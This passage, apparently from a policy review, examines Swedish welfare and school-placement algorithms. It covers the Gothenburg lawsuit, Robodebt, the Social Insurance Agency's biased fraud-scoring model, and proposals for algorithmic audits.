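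Few researchers outside Kaun's circle seem to have taken up mundanization. Some social work researchers have cited her for the general point that automation promises efficiency, which doesn't depend on her argument about definitions. Stranz, Germundsson and colleagues (2024) compared social assistance decisions before and after automation in *Automatisering av ekonomiskt bistånd* and did not cite her. They did cite Svensson's inventory, the interviews by Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, the union's 2021 consultation response and two opinion pieces by Vinge and Erkers. The union's side of the Trelleborg dispute therefore reached their research through sources other than Kaun. The concept hasn't attracted much open disagreement either. Assem Hemmat's criticisms come closest, but they concern Kaun's later book with Masso.

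Kaun used the term mundanization again in her 2022 chapter with Rahm and in the 2025 book, but she has used different ideas in other work. In *Automation scenarios*, Kaun, Larsson and Masso (2025) surveyed public attitudes to automated decision-making by presenting three scenarios to respondents, including 1,500 people in Estonia. A library record for that article lists scenarios, welfare fraud and predictive policing among its subjects, but not mundanization. The survey adds some of the citizen perspective missing from the Trelleborg article, although a sample of the whole population gives little information about people who depend on social assistance.

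Kaun manages AUTO-WELF, a research project that compares welfare automation across Europe, according to Södertörn University's *Automating Welfare*. In a policy brief, AUTO-WELF (2025) counts both "fully and semi-automated systems" as welfare automation, from decision trees to chatbots that use large language models. Under this definition, Trelleborg's software is automation even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The definition is practical because researchers can study a system without first settling what its owners should call it. It also sets aside the disagreement that Kaun used mundanization to explain.

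### Gothenburg's school placements

The best evidence for Kaun's claim that definitions have consequences comes from a lawsuit her article does not cover. In spring 2020, Gothenburg used an algorithm to allocate school places for the first time. It made 12,000 placements, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022). One of the children it placed was the son of Charlotta Kronblad, a former lawyer who researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. Kronblad sued the city and lost. She later described the case in Vinge and Fjaestad's 2025 collection, *Algorithmic Rule*. Much of the published detail therefore comes from her, though the city's auditors confirmed the main facts.

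Under Swedish law, a child should get the school the parents choose unless this would deprive another child of a place at a nearby school. A city that ranks children by distance has to use the walking or cycling distance. Gothenburg's system measured in a straight line, and a large river divides the city, so the system treated schools on the far bank as close by. Some children faced commutes of an hour. Each misplaced child also took a place from a child who lived near that school, who then had to go elsewhere.

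Parents noticed because they compared results. Kronblad's son's classmates were going to eight different schools, and four children from the same block had places at four of them. The city had not told parents that it was using an algorithm, but the placements were strange enough for them to notice. Applicants in Trelleborg would have found a similar error much harder to spot, because few people compare welfare refusals with their neighbours.

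In May 2020, Kronblad asked the administrative court to review the legality of the code and of the whole process. An appeal against her son's placement could have helped only him. She argued that the city had acted unlawfully by measuring distance incorrectly, neglecting parents' choices, and automating decisions. At the time, municipalities could use such software only to support human decisions.

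The city replied that the system was only decision support but submitted no evidence for this. The court held that Kronblad had to prove that the decisions were "made by computer software and not by municipal delegates". She had analysed the actual placements to infer the system's rules, but the judges did not think this was enough, and they did not ask the city for the code.

Kronblad could not supply it. In an article published two months before the book by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, a Brussels think tank, she counted about 20 emails she had sent asking for the algorithm (FEPS, 2025). The city neither sent it nor formally refused. Ramel had won Trelleborg's code by appealing against a refusal, but Kronblad had no formal refusal to appeal against. Her position was closer to that of Vinge, who waited almost a year for an answer.

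The administrative court of appeal declined to hear the case, and Kronblad turned to the Supreme Administrative Court. While she waited, the city's auditors published their report in March 2021. They found that the school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about straight-line distances. The authority had also made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions, because it worried that administrators might be tempted to change individual results. The person who had formally made the decisions had not seen them.

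Kronblad submitted the report as new evidence, but the Supreme Administrative Court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, and no court ever examined the algorithm. The city had offered to correct the placements of 450 children whom it had sent more than eight kilometres from home, against its own rules. The Stockholm School of Economics put the total number of wrongly placed children at over 1,000, while Kronblad wrote in 2025 that about 700 had to complete lower secondary school in the wrong place. The lower figure may leave out children who later moved.

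This case supports Kaun's claim. The city called the software decision support, which would make the arrangement lawful, and the court let that description stand even though the auditors' findings make it hard to believe. The judges did not find that officials had made the decisions, only that Kronblad had failed to prove otherwise. If the city had carried the burden of proof, the same description might well have failed. Kaun pays close attention to how people define a system but much less to who has to prove that a definition is true, which is what settled this case.

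Kronblad proposes reversing the burden of proof in such cases and letting courts review the code. She argues that the judges could have done more under existing law, because they had a duty to investigate and Swedish courts sometimes shift the burden when only one side has the evidence.

Kronblad and the researchers Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring attribute the Gothenburg affair to what institutions avoided knowing. The school authority dismissed warnings and chose not to look at the results, and the courts applied procedural rules made for an older kind of administration. In Willim's account, people stop noticing a technology partly because they get used to it, but Gothenburg's system was new. It was also simple enough that Kronblad compares it to a white box "wrapped up in black paper". Mundanization is a poor explanation for this ignorance, which came from decisions by officials and judges.

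### A more successful lawsuit in Australia

Litigation over automated decisions has achieved more in Australia, at least for the people who sued. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government used an automated system to claim money back from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. Tribunal rulings, press reports and two official reports failed to stop it. The government then settled a class action, agreeing to repay more than A$751 million and withdraw over A$1 billion in debt notices.

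For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 Australian litigators, policy specialists and scholars about such cases. One called the work "retrofitting", or adapting old laws to new circumstances. Kaun saw something similar in Trelleborg, where Ramel used a right from 1766 to obtain software. But the Robodebt settlement set no binding precedent. Fraser and Stardust also found that the courts struggle with harm that affects a whole group, as Kronblad had learned in Gothenburg.

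The Robodebt claimants had an advantage over Ramel, Vinge and Kronblad because they were disputing debts and could point to a sum of money that the government had demanded from them. They probably had less need to win an argument about what the software was or who had made the decision. Such definitions may matter most when a claimant is seeking information or challenging a whole system.

### What the 2022 amendment changed

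An amendment that took effect in July 2022 allowed Swedish municipalities to let software make final decisions. From then on, a municipality could admit that a decision was fully automated without admitting that it had broken the law.

Kaun argues that the definition of a technology affects how the law treats it. The amendment shows that the law can also affect the definition, by making it more or less useful to the people who rely on it. Researchers could have tested this by interviewing Trelleborg's managers again after July 2022. If the managers had started to speak freely of automated decisions, legal risk would seem to explain much of their earlier choice of words.

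The label still matters to applicants because their right to an explanation is still clearest for fully automated decisions. A municipality that would rather not explain its software therefore has a reason to say that a caseworker was involved. The amendment made it easier to automate lawfully, but it did not settle how much an authority must tell applicants it refuses.

Vinge's position has changed along with the law. In 2020, his claim that Trelleborg was acting illegally depended on a clear line between making a decision and supporting one. In their 2025 introduction, Vinge and Fjaestad argue that this line means little in practice, because people tend to trust what a machine produces and an individual employee may find it difficult or even impossible to reject a decision that the software proposes. Gothenburg was a more extreme case, because the responsible official did not see the proposals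 at all. The argument is weaker for a municipality where caseworkers check each proposal and sometimes overrule it, but someone would have to count how often that happens.

### The Social Insurance Agency's refusals

Ramel's victory in 2020 did little to help journalists who wanted to examine a much larger system. The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan), which pays national benefits such as parental allowance, uses machine learning to score applicants and select some for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, first asked for information about this in October 2021, and the agency immediately refused.

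Over the next three years, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* sent dozens of requests, nearly all without success, and went to court twice, according to Lighthouse's *Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*. The agency argued that disclosure would help fraudsters avoid detection, and it would not say how many people its models had flagged. As a test, the reporters requested figures already published in the agency's annual reports, and it said these were confidential too.

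In the methodology it published with the investigation, Lighthouse Reports called the agency by far the least transparent of the bodies it had approached in nine countries, some of which had handed over source code or even working models. This is hard to reconcile with Sweden's reputation for openness, but it does not contradict the Trelleborg ruling, because the court in that case did not have to consider whether people could use the code to cheat. Cheating is a more plausible concern for a fraud detection model than for a program that applies published rules on social assistance, but it can hardly justify withholding figures from an annual report.

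The reporters eventually got data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency (ISF), which had studied one of the agency's models in 2018 and concluded that the model did not treat people equally. When the reporters asked for the data behind its report, the ISF released the same dataset that the agency had refused to disclose. The data covered 6,129 people whom the agency had investigated in 2017 over temporary parental allowance, which compensates parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had picked 5,082 of them, and the agency had chosen the other 1,047 at random.

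The model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men, and about 2.5 times as likely to select people with a foreign background as people with a Swedish one. Among parents who had made no mistakes, it flagged women 1.7 times as often as men. Other measures were less one-sided. For instance, the model's flags were somewhat more likely to be correct for people with a foreign background than for people with a Swedish one. The results therefore depend partly on which definition of fairness one prefers, but the reporters had figures to use in that debate.

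They did so without seeing any code. The journalists who read Trelleborg's code, however, did not have the data it worked on. A record of a system's results is probably more useful than its code for finding out whether it treats groups differently.

The agency did not dispute the analysis, but replied that being selected for investigation was not a disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. Officials in Trelleborg and Gothenburg had defended their systems in much the same way. But selection can itself cause harm, because the agency can delay payments while it investigates, and parents may have to manage without the money.

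### Did automation make decisions less generous?

Kaun did not measure how automation affected decisions. Stranz and colleagues tried to do this for social assistance, using 800 cases from four medium-sized Swedish municipalities, half from before the municipalities introduced robotic process automation and half from after. When they wrote, around 10 percent of municipalities used such software for social assistance, roughly twice the share in Svensson's 2019 inventory.

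Assessments were far less generous after automation, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the use of the software and whether an applicant was judged eligible. Both findings can be true if something else changed over the same period. Generosity fell most noticeably for applications that went beyond the national standard, a fixed amount for everyday costs such as food and clothing. Requests for other expenses were much more likely to be refused. If such requests made up a larger share of the later cases, decisions would look less generous overall even if caseworkers treated similar requests as before.

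A municipality may also have tightened its policy or reorganised the work when it brought in the software. According to AUTO-WELF, automation often comes with changes in staff tasks and responsibilities, as it did in Trelleborg. Comparing the same municipalities before and after automation cannot easily separate these causes, so researchers would also need cases from municipalities that did not automate during those years.

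The study gives people who worry about automated welfare a good reason to investigate further, but it is not evidence that the software made decisions harsher. It offers some support to Trelleborg's project leader, because the researchers concluded that individual assessments still needed human involvement. It cannot test Kaun's claim about definitions, because it compares periods with and without the software rather than offices that describe the same software differently.

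### From open code to audits

*Algorithmic Rule*, an expanded translation of a Swedish book, came out in November 2025. It includes a chapter by Kaun and Maris Männiste on how people deal with local government in the age of AI. Kaun had interviewed Vinge for her article, he edited her work for the book, and his union was one of the publishers. The book therefore does not independently confirm what either of them had argued about Trelleborg.

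In their introduction, Vinge and Fjaestad describe open-source code as a solid foundation for scrutiny. Ideally, they would like public authorities to write their own software and share it with one another. But they do not think open code is enough to give citizens influence, because the values and rules built into a program are hard to examine. The journalists in Trelleborg had trouble with 136,000 lines of code, and Vinge and Fjaestad write that even experts cannot review millions.

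Their solution, which they call algorithmic auditing, resembles the outside checks that Vinge's union raised in 2021. An impartial auditor would confirm that an algorithm does what its owner says it does and nothing else. They admit this would be a large undertaking, since ordinary auditing already employs tens of thousands of people in Sweden. They expect the cost to be a fraction of the benefits as algorithms take on a larger role, but they give no figures for either.

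An audit could avoid some of the obstacles that Ramel and later journalists met. An auditor could read a fraud detection model in confidence, so the Social Insurance Agency could not object that disclosure would help fraudsters. An auditor could also have found the residents' identity numbers in Trelleborg's files before anyone sent them to a newspaper. Vinge would still not have got the explanation he asked for in 2018 unless the auditor also had to publish one that an applicant could follow.

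The proposal needs a stricter test than whether a program works as described. Gothenburg's system apparently measured distances in a straight line, as the school authority had specified, so an auditor who only compared the program with its specification could have approved it. The auditor would also have to compare it with the Education Act and the case law, which takes legal knowledge as much as technical skill.

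The response to an audit also matters. In 2018, the ISF reported unequal treatment at the Social Insurance Agency, but the agency rejected its conclusions. Gothenburg's auditors confirmed the errors in the school placements within a year, but most of the children stayed where the algorithm had put them. Unless auditors can order an authority to correct its decisions, or a court must consider their findings, people in the same position would still depend on the authority's willingness to act.
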